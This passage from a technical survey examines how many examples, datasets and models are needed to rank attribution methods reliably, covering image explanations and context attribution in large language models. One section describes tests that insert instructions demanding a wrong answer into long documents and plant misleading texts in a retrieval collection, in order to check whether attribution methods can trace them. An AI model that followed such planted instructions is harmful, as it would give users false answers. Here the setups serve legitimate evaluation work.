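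The modified training used partly masked images, images with small changes designed to mislead the network, or a training objective that discourages overconfidence. With masked images and the new objective, RISE's share of first places on the bird images rose from about 60% to more than 80% on one metric. No training change or combination was best for every group of methods. The same combination raised the average alpha of the four input-altering methods by 0.11, but their minimum benchmark size grew from 70.0% to 75.6%. Alpha reflects the whole ranking, whereas the minimum size depends mostly on how far the first method leads the second.

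Gomez and Mouchère's calculation doesn't match their sampling method, which matters for anyone planning a test. They describe drawing the smaller set from the full one without replacement, so no image comes up twice. But they calculate the probability with the multinomial distribution, which assumes independent draws in which an image can come up again.

With two methods, the independent version is easy to work out. If one method wins on a share p of images, the number needed to keep it first with 95% probability is roughly

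n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

This gives about 65 images at p = 0.60 and about 1,700 at p = 0.52. For a given p, the task is easier with more than two methods, because the other methods split the remaining first places.

Now suppose the 52% comes from a test in which one method won on 104 of 200 images. A random subset of about 180 of those images, drawn without replacement, would reproduce the result with 95% probability, but only because it contains most of the full set. The test hasn't shown which method is better, since 104 wins out of 200 are compatible with a true share anywhere between about 45% and 59%. Reproducing the result on a subset therefore doesn't show that 200 images are enough.

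The independent version is therefore more useful for designing a benchmark, since it treats the images as a sample of those a user will meet. But Gomez and Mouchère search only up to the size of the full set, so their averages may understate how many images the closest comparisons need.

The formula also treats the observed share of wins as exact. If a method wins on 120 of 200 images, the formula gives an estimate of 65 images, but the method's true share probably lies between 53% and 67%. A tester would need about 750 images if the true share were 53%, and about 20 if it were 67%.

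### Margins of error for average scores

Counting first places ignores how large each win is. A method that wins narrowly on 60% of images and loses badly on the rest comes first by this count but has the lower average score. To compare averages, a tester subtracts one method's score from the other's on every example. The 95% margin of error for the average difference is then

1.96 × standard deviation of the differences / √(number of examples)

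If we assume for illustration that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is 0.042 with 200 examples and 0.006 with the 9,824 in the e-SNLI test set. Halving the margin always takes four times as many examples. With the same standard deviation, a tester would need about 780 examples to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03 between two methods.

The standard deviation varies between metrics and datasets, so it has to come from a pilot study. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which covers the accuracy of medical models rather than explanations, found that a precise and trustworthy margin required anywhere from tens to thousands of examples. It found that the percentile bootstrap was the most dependable way to calculate margins. In this method, the tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement,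 recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. This takes little computing because the tester reuses the scores instead of running the model again.

Bootstrap samples can also show how stable a whole ranking is. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) did this for a test in which AI models that read text and images replace human judges of explanations. Samples of 100 reproduced 93.4% of the pairwise orderings in the full data, and samples of 300 reproduced 96.7%.

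Such averages overstate how reliable a ranking is, because most pairs in it are far apart and easy to order. In *PubTables-v2* (2025), a benchmark for extracting tables from documents, using 63 of the 7,680 test pages put about 90% of all pairs of models in the right order, but only 67% of pairs next to each other in the ranking. The complete ranking was right less than 1% of the time. A benchmark of attribution methods that are close in quality would face the same problem.

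### Differences that are significant and differences that matter

In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) applied significance tests to the results of seven attribution methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions. A network classified each lesion as melanoma or not. The score measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, because it was based on how well the highlighted area overlapped with an outline of the lesion.

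Aksoy compared every pair of methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between two methods' scores by absolute size and checks whether those in favour of one method have higher ranks overall. It doesn't require normally distributed scores. Seven methods make 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about one false difference on average. Aksoy therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/21, the next below 0.05/20, and so on.

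XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, came first with an average of 0.184, ahead of LIME at 0.141 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷). The differences were not significant between SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients (0.117) and GradCAM (0.115), or between two other versions of integrated gradients (0.098 and 0.097). The averages alone give seven distinct ranks, but the test does not support the order within these two pairs.

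With enough images, any real difference becomes statistically significant, so a tiny p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. Aksoy also reports the median difference for each pair, which was 0.039 for XRAI against LIME and 0.108 for XRAI against plain integrated gradients. Using more images makes these estimates more precise but doesn't inflate them.

Dividing the images by lesion size changed the order considerably:

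| Method | Small lesions (133) | Medium (160) | Large (207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| LIME | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.194 |
| SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| GradCAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients, guided | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| Integrated gradients, plain | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

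The blurred version of integrated gradients ranks second on small lesions but second from last on large ones, so LIME's second place overall depends on how many large lesions are in the sample.

Dividing the sample also widens the margins of error. Aksoy writes that XRAI substantially outperformed every alternative on small lesions, but it led the blurred version by only 0.010. Based on the published standard deviations, the margin of error for that lead is about 0.017 if the two methods' scores are unrelated, and smaller if they rise and fall together. A sample of 500 was enough to separate XRAI from LIME overall, but 133 small lesions may be too few to show which method works best on them.

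### Rankings that change with the dataset and the model

A larger sample from the same source can't correct for a poor choice of metric. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the lowest-scored pixels first, the edge detector was among the best methods. The margins of error were very small because they used 10,000 images, but the metric was measuring something other than faithfulness. The cut-off for counting a pixel as highlighted mattered just as much in Aksoy's data. On the same 500 images, LIME ranked fourth of seven with a cut-off of 0.3 and first with 0.7.

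Metrics meant to measure the same property can also disagree about individual methods. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics. They checked whether the metrics for each property, such as faithfulness, agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For four of the methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the metrics agreed more closely than random rankings in only about 27% of the image tests.

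A larger sample from one dataset also doesn't show whether a result holds on others. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues tested 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They closely compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which takes longer because it averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images. They measured effect size as the share of images on which one method scored better than the other. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80% of images for most metrics. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepSHAP scored worse on most images for almost every metric.

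With 256 images, the margin of error for a share of 60% is about six percentage points, so sampling noise does not explain a change from 70% to below 50%. Testing all the digits in MNIST would have made the result more precise, but it would still have been wrong for ImageNet. The cause of the change is less clear, because Gevaert and colleagues used a different network for each dataset.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) separated the two influences in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four datasets. They paired each of three networks with each of three datasets and compared the resulting rankings of the methods, counting a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

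| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network, with the same dataset | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset, with the same network | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal (highest or lowest scores first) | 0 of 9 |

A correlation below 0.8 requires some methods to move more than one place, so near-ties between neighbours can't account for it. If the methods in first and second place swapped, and likewise third and fourth, fifth and sixth, and seventh and eighth, the correlation would still be 0.90.

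The rankings did stay almost the same when Duan and colleagues tested one network after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data. Testing a second architecture is therefore a better check of whether a ranking is general than retesting the first at another stage of training. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (*Does Explainability Transfer?*, 2026) extended the comparison to transformers and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over. For example, on a common test that compares the highlighted area with a box drawn around the object, methods related to GradCAM scored highest on convolutional networks and most transformers but did poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. A stricter comparison with pixel-level outlines showed that even the high scores came largely from the box test reaching its ceiling, not from accurate highlighting.

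Meta-Rank combines its 26 test cases into a single leaderboard. For each pair of methods, it takes the share P of cases in which the first beats the second and converts it to log(P / (1 − P)). A method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases gets log(20/6) = 1.20 for that pair. Duan and colleagues then derive one score per method from all the pairs. Input × gradient ranks first (2.32) and integrated gradients second (2.07).

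The leaderboard is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the model they want to explain. It is weak evidence about any particular model because the individual rankings differ so much. It also depends on the mix of cases, and 10 of the 26 use the same collection of satellite and aerial images.

### Several small datasets or one large one

Whether to spread a fixed number of examples over several datasets depends on how much the gap between two methods varies from dataset to dataset. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap between datasets and σ the standard deviation of the differences between examples within a dataset. With J datasets of n examples each, the standard error of the average gap is

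√(τ²/J + σ²/(Jn))

If τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.3 as before, one dataset with 2,000 examples gives a standard error of 0.050. Ten datasets with 200 examples each, the same total, give 0.017. Enlarging the single dataset to 10,000 examples leaves the error at 0.050, because nearly all of it comes from having sampled only one dataset.

The reversal on MNIST suggests that τ is often large, so a claim that one attribution method is generally better needs several datasets. A few are rarely enough, however. A common procedure ranks the methods on each dataset, averages the ranks, and requires the averages of two methods to differ by at least

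q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

for k methods and N datasets, where q is a tabulated value that grows with k. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compared seven ways of producing written explanations on six datasets and needed a gap of 3.68 ranks, when the largest possible gap is 6. By the same formula, detecting a gap of two ranks would take 21 datasets. Nishankar and colleagues had eight networks and 11 methods that work on all of them. Treating each network as the unit, the required gap is 5.3 ranks, so only the best and worst methods can be told apart.

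The number of examples in each dataset does not appear in this formula. More examples make each dataset's ranking less noisy, but the procedure still treats that ranking as one observation. *DocXEval* also ranks methods within each combination of dataset and model before averaging, and many of the methods it compares remain statistically indistinguishable.

The datasets should also differ in ways that might affect the ranking. The five used by Gomez and Mouchère range from birds to embryos, but all involve telling similar-looking classes apart, and the network design is always the same. Each dataset must be large enough to train a competent classifier. For small datasets, this is a greater obstacle than the size of the test set.

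One large dataset is better when the model and its use are already fixed. A hospital that wants to explain its own skin-lesion classifier gains little from tests on birds and cars. It needs enough of its own images to compare the methods separately on small lesions, where the best method may differ. Gevaert and colleagues recommend testing this way for each specific use, starting with a pilot study. In their ImageNet example, they ran every metric on 64 images, dropped those with an alpha below 0.3, and kept metrics that did not duplicate one another. This reduces the number of images needed for the main test. However, it selects metrics for consistency, so a metric that consistently scores an edge detector highly would still pass.

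## Explaining large language models: which part of the context an answer relied on

The explanation methods tested so far score parts of an input by their effect on a label. People often give a large language model documents along with a question, and the model writes an answer. Context attribution scores the sentences, passages or documents in the prompt by their effect on that answer. The tester rarely trains the model, so whether there was enough training data matters much less than whether the model had learned the answer before it received the documents.

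### Effect and support

A citation is meant to show that a source supports a statement, while context attribution looks for the part of the context that caused the model to make the statement. Suppose a report says, "Profit rose from 3 million in 2024 to 5 million in 2025," and a model asked about 2024 answers "5 million". A citation checker should find no source, because nothing in the report supports this answer, but context attribution should find the sentence that the model misread. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution.

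Support is not easy to measure either. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic measures of support with human judgements. It scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored 0.90 on a dataset of short claims but 0.53 on one of long answers. BERTScore, which measures the similarity of words in context, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers. The best measure on each dataset was a poor choice for the other.

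### How ContextCite works

ContextCite extends LIME from labels to written answers. The model first answers with the full context, which ContextCite splits into sentences. ContextCite then drops each sentence with a probability of one half, gives the model the rest, and records the probability that the model would produce the original answer. After repeating this for, say, 32 random subsets, it fits the equation

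log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was dropped. The weights w are the attribution scores. The left side is the log-odds, which, unlike a probability, is not limited to values between 0 and 1.

Suppose b is −3, one sentence has a weight of 4, another has 2, and the rest have 0. The equation predicts a probability of 0.95 with both sentences, 0.73 with only the first, 0.27 with only the second and 0.05 with neither.

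Ordinary linear regression would need at least as many subsets as sentences. ContextCite uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, so 32 subsets were enough for one context of 98 sentences. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for most answers by the language model Llama-3-8B. It can fail when several sentences state the same fact, which can also make removal tests misleading.

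### Three datasets and two removal-based measures

Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose datasets that differ in the length of the context and in what the model has to do with it:

| Dataset | Task | Average sentences in the context |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Answer a question from one Wikipedia article | 165.8 |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several short documents, some of them irrelevant | 42.0 |
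| CNN/DailyMail | Summarise a news article | 32.4 |

They tested up to 1,000 random examples from each, leaving out contexts too long for Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token limit. They did not need human rationales, because both of their measures rely on removing text. The top-k drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scored sentences are removed. The linear datamodeling score takes random subsets of the context, adds up the sentence scores in each, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's probabilities given each subset.

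With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. But the linear datamodeling score tests almost exactly what ContextCite is fitted to predict, so it favours ContextCite, much as ERASER's removal test may have favoured LIME. The top-k drop is hard to compare across datasets because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so it can fall further for a long summary sentence than for a two-word answer.

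### When the model can answer without the documents

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and includes the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." An annotator would mark that sentence as the evidence. Removing it might lower the probability of "Canberra" only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the model already learned the fact in training. A method that scores the sentence near zero is right about its effect, but is penalized when evaluated against the annotation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can give such low scores to supporting sentences.

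Researchers know what data a small classifier was trained on and can ask whether there was enough of it. Developers of language models often don't disclose their training data, so a tester can't look up whether it contained a given fact. More training data generally makes a model better, but it also makes annotated evidence less reliable as ground truth, because the model can answer more questions without the evidence.

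Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, dealt with this by adding known material to the models' unknown training data. They compared LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with copies they had trained further on cybersecurity texts. They then asked both versions multiple-choice questions on the subject without any context. The extra training raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. The copies had clearly learned the material, although the original models already knew some of it.

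The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 questions. Each comes with six passages, three from the collection used for the extra training and three from a collection kept out of it. A search program found ten candidates in each collection, and the language model GPT-4o chose the three most relevant from each. GPT-4o then rewrote the six passages as one continuous document, keeping track of where each passage came from.

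### Accuracy instead of probability

Trinh and colleagues measure whether the model answers correctly, not how probable its original answer is. They run the original model with no context, with the full context, with only the k highest-scored passages, and with everything except those. Two ratios follow:

utility = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy without context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy without context)

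removal impact = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy without context)

If accuracy is 50% without context, 90% with all of it, 80% with only the top passages and 70% with everything except those passages, utility is 0.75 and removal impact is 0.50. Their geometric mean, 0.61, measures the quality of the selection. A separate score compares how a method ranks the same passages for the original model and for the further-trained copy, with most of the weight on the top of the ranking.

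The table gives the quality of the top three passages and the agreement between the two rankings. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of answer and context words, and TracLLM repeatedly splits the context into groups and discards those with low scores.

| Method | Quality: LLaMA3-8B | Quality: Qwen3-8B | Quality: Qwen3-32B | Agreement: LLaMA3-8B | Agreement: Qwen3-8B | Agreement: Qwen3-32B |
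|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

TracLLM had the best quality in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of passages. But the LLaMA3-8B scores are coarse. For three of the four methods, every utility and removal score on that model is a multiple of one eighth. This would happen if the context had raised the number of correct answers by only eight, or accuracy by eight whole percentage points. A difference of one answer or one percentage point would then change a score by 0.125, which is as large as many of the gaps between methods.

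By the formula that Trinh and colleagues use, two random rankings of six passages would have an average agreement score of about 0.33, so TracLLM's rankings for the two versions of a model are barely more alike than chance. Further training on any texts might have caused some of this change. Training another copy of the model on unrelated texts would show how much.

Whether an unstable ranking is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that supports a correct answer to keep its score even if the model has learned its content. This suits a system that uses the scores to choose which evidence to show readers. But if the passage no longer affects the answer, a faithful contributive score should fall, and the agreement measure penalises methods whose scores do.

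### Telling memory from context

Trinh and colleagues also used each method's scores to predict whether a passage came from the texts used for the extra training. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. The methods can't identify where a passage came from, but this is weak evidence that they misjudge its effect. The test included only questions that the further-trained model answered correctly without context, so that model may not have needed any of the six passages. If it didn't, a faithful method could score all of them near zero.

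Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed the documents rather than the models. They used 800 factual questions with five retrieved passages each, and looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false number, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. They discarded unclear cases.

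Memory accounted for 1.2% of the answers from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% from Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% from Llama-3.1-8B. The rate depends on how implausible the change is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. An early version of the test left the original numbers in the passages' titles, where the model could still read them, and correcting this roughly halved the rates.

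For Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite could not tell answers drawn from the context from answers drawn from memory. Its AUROC was 0.507, with a wide 95% interval (0.41 to 0.61) because only 35 answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, whereas changing a fact forces the model to choose between answers. Comparing a model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the context worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79 across six models.

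Even that comparison mostly detects whether the model could have answered from memory, not whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without passages, but when given the edited passage, it followed the passage in 191 of those cases. Finding a fact in a model's training data therefore does not show that the model did not rely on the same fact in the prompt.

Support checks did no better than chance at detecting answers that models gave from memory, with an average AUROC of 0.51. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. But at least part of the failure lies with the checker, because the edits had removed the original number from every passage and an accurate checker should have flagged the contradiction.

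### Marked sentences and planted passages

HotpotQA has human-marked supporting sentences for more than 7,000 validation questions. Its documents come from Wikipedia, which most language models have probably trained on, so a model may answer from memory. A tester can reduce this problem by asking each question with and without the documents and keeping only those the model gets right only with the documents. Abbas and colleagues found that memory accounted for 2.9% of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B could not produce unaided, compared with 13.2% of those it could, which suggests that this filter helps. The remaining questions will tend to concern obscure facts, though. The marks also show only which sentences support the answer, and the model may have used an unmarked sentence containing the same fact.

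*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) builds its test from two passages. One comes from a story summary and is irrelevant, and the other comes from a science dataset and contains the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mark the words needed for the answer. The tester knows which passage holds the evidence, but most language models can answer basic science questions from memory.

False information avoids this difficulty, because a model is unlikely to have learned it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in documents of about 10,000 to 18,000 words. They divided the documents into 100-word passages and counted those containing any of the inserted text as correct. In another test, they added five texts supporting a wrong answer to the collection that a search program draws on, and retrieved 50 texts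 for each question. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset of each kind, where precision is the share of selected passages that were planted:

| Method | Inserted instructions: precision | Seconds per prompt | Planted texts: precision | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
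| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |
| The model's own citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |

Leave-one-out fails because removing one of five copies leaves four others that have the same effect. Each planted text is enough to produce the wrong answer by itself, so giving the model one passage at a time does almost as well as TracLLM, and takes about a hundredth of the time. This simpler method would do worse if the answer required two passages, such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". A test with planted text therefore favours methods suited to the way the text was planted, as did the earlier tests with features planted in training data.

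*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) plants sentences in contexts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. It has versions in which a planted fact agrees with common knowledge and versions in which it conflicts. Models have to cite the planted sentences, but a tester could also run context attribution on both kinds of version to see how much the model's memory changes the scores.

### Small sets with human rationales

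For tasks that depend on the wording of a text, researchers can still use human rationales to test plausibility. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* asked four language models to label texts and then name the words that justified the label. It used three datasets to cover different lengths and levels of difficulty:

| Dataset | Task | Size | Annotators |
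|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of film-review sentences | 263 sentences, plus 250 with Danish and Italian translations | About 8 per sentence; 2 per language for the translated set |
| RaFoLa | Signs of forced labour in news articles | 989 articles | 2, with 100 articles marked by both |
| Climate-Fever | Whether Wikipedia extracts support a claim about the climate | 104 claims with 520 extracts | 3 |

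SST already had rationales in three languages. RaFoLa has much longer texts and is less likely than SST to be in the models' training data. The researchers collected the Climate-Fever rationales themselves and chose claims that were easy to understand. Even so, the annotators' average pairwise kappa was only 0.36.

The models' F1 was at least 0.98 on the English SST sentences, between 0.25 and 0.79 on RaFoLa depending on the model and the sign of forced labour, and between 0.24 and 0.45 on the climate claims. The models thus performed worse on the less familiar texts. For SST and RaFoLa, the study requested an explanation only when the label was correct, so a weak model provides fewer explanations to test, and these come from the easier texts.

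Agreement between the models' explanations and the human rationales depended strongly on text length and task difficulty. On the English SST sentences, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The study preferred kappa to F1 because chance agreement raises F1 more when people mark close to half of the words. The gradient-based attribution methods often highlighted punctuation and formatting instead of meaningful words, though the models may have relied on those tokens.

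### The cost of repeated model calls

ContextCite with 32 subsets takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. Testing one method on one model with 1,000 questions therefore takes 32,000 model calls. Leave-one-out requires a call for every sentence, or about 166,000 calls for 1,000 TyDi QA articles of average length. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only the 32-subset version of ContextCite and fewer competing methods.

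Wang and colleagues used only the first 100 of 200 documents in each of their long-document datasets to save computation. On the slowest dataset, TracLLM took 645 seconds per prompt, or about 18 hours for 100 documents, and Shapley sampling took 1,043 seconds, or about 29 hours. A hundred documents are enough to distinguish a precision of 0.94 from one of 0.17, but not to distinguish two methods of similar quality. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) used only seven prompts, with eight models and one response to each prompt. Seven prompts are enough to illustrate a method, but one unusual prompt could change any ranking.

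Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that the number of calls need not grow with the length of the context. They estimate all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of calls proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. Provably, no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee assumes that the combined effects of several tokens shrink quickly as more tokens are involved. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internals. The experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. A leave-one-out method that takes less computation would still miss repeated evidence, as leave-one-out did with the five inserted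 instructions.

### Words, sentences or documents

The size of the scored unit changes how hard a test is. Each WMDP-Cyber++ context has six passages, so removing the top three takes away half of it. An average TyDi QA article has 166 sentences, so removing the top three takes away less than 2%. If only one unit is relevant, a random pick has a one in six chance of finding it among the passages and a one in 166 chance among the sentences.

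Smaller units also depend more on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence changes the meaning of the last one, because "he" then refers to John. When they scored single words on 1,000 questions about short texts, ContextCite predicted the effects of removal less accurately than it did for sentences. The researchers suggest that answers depend on many words at once and that words interact more strongly than sentences do.

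The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison between models, at least for citations. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 585 questions about long documents divided into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. They scored whether the cited blocks supported each statement, and compared only statements citing similar amounts of text. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored higher than Llama-70B with two-sentence blocks (0.536 against 0.398), but Llama-70B overtook it with four-sentence blocks, scoring 0.677. Nobody has shown the same reversal for contributive scores, but anyone comparing context attribution methods should at least use the same units for every method and repeat the test with a second unit size.
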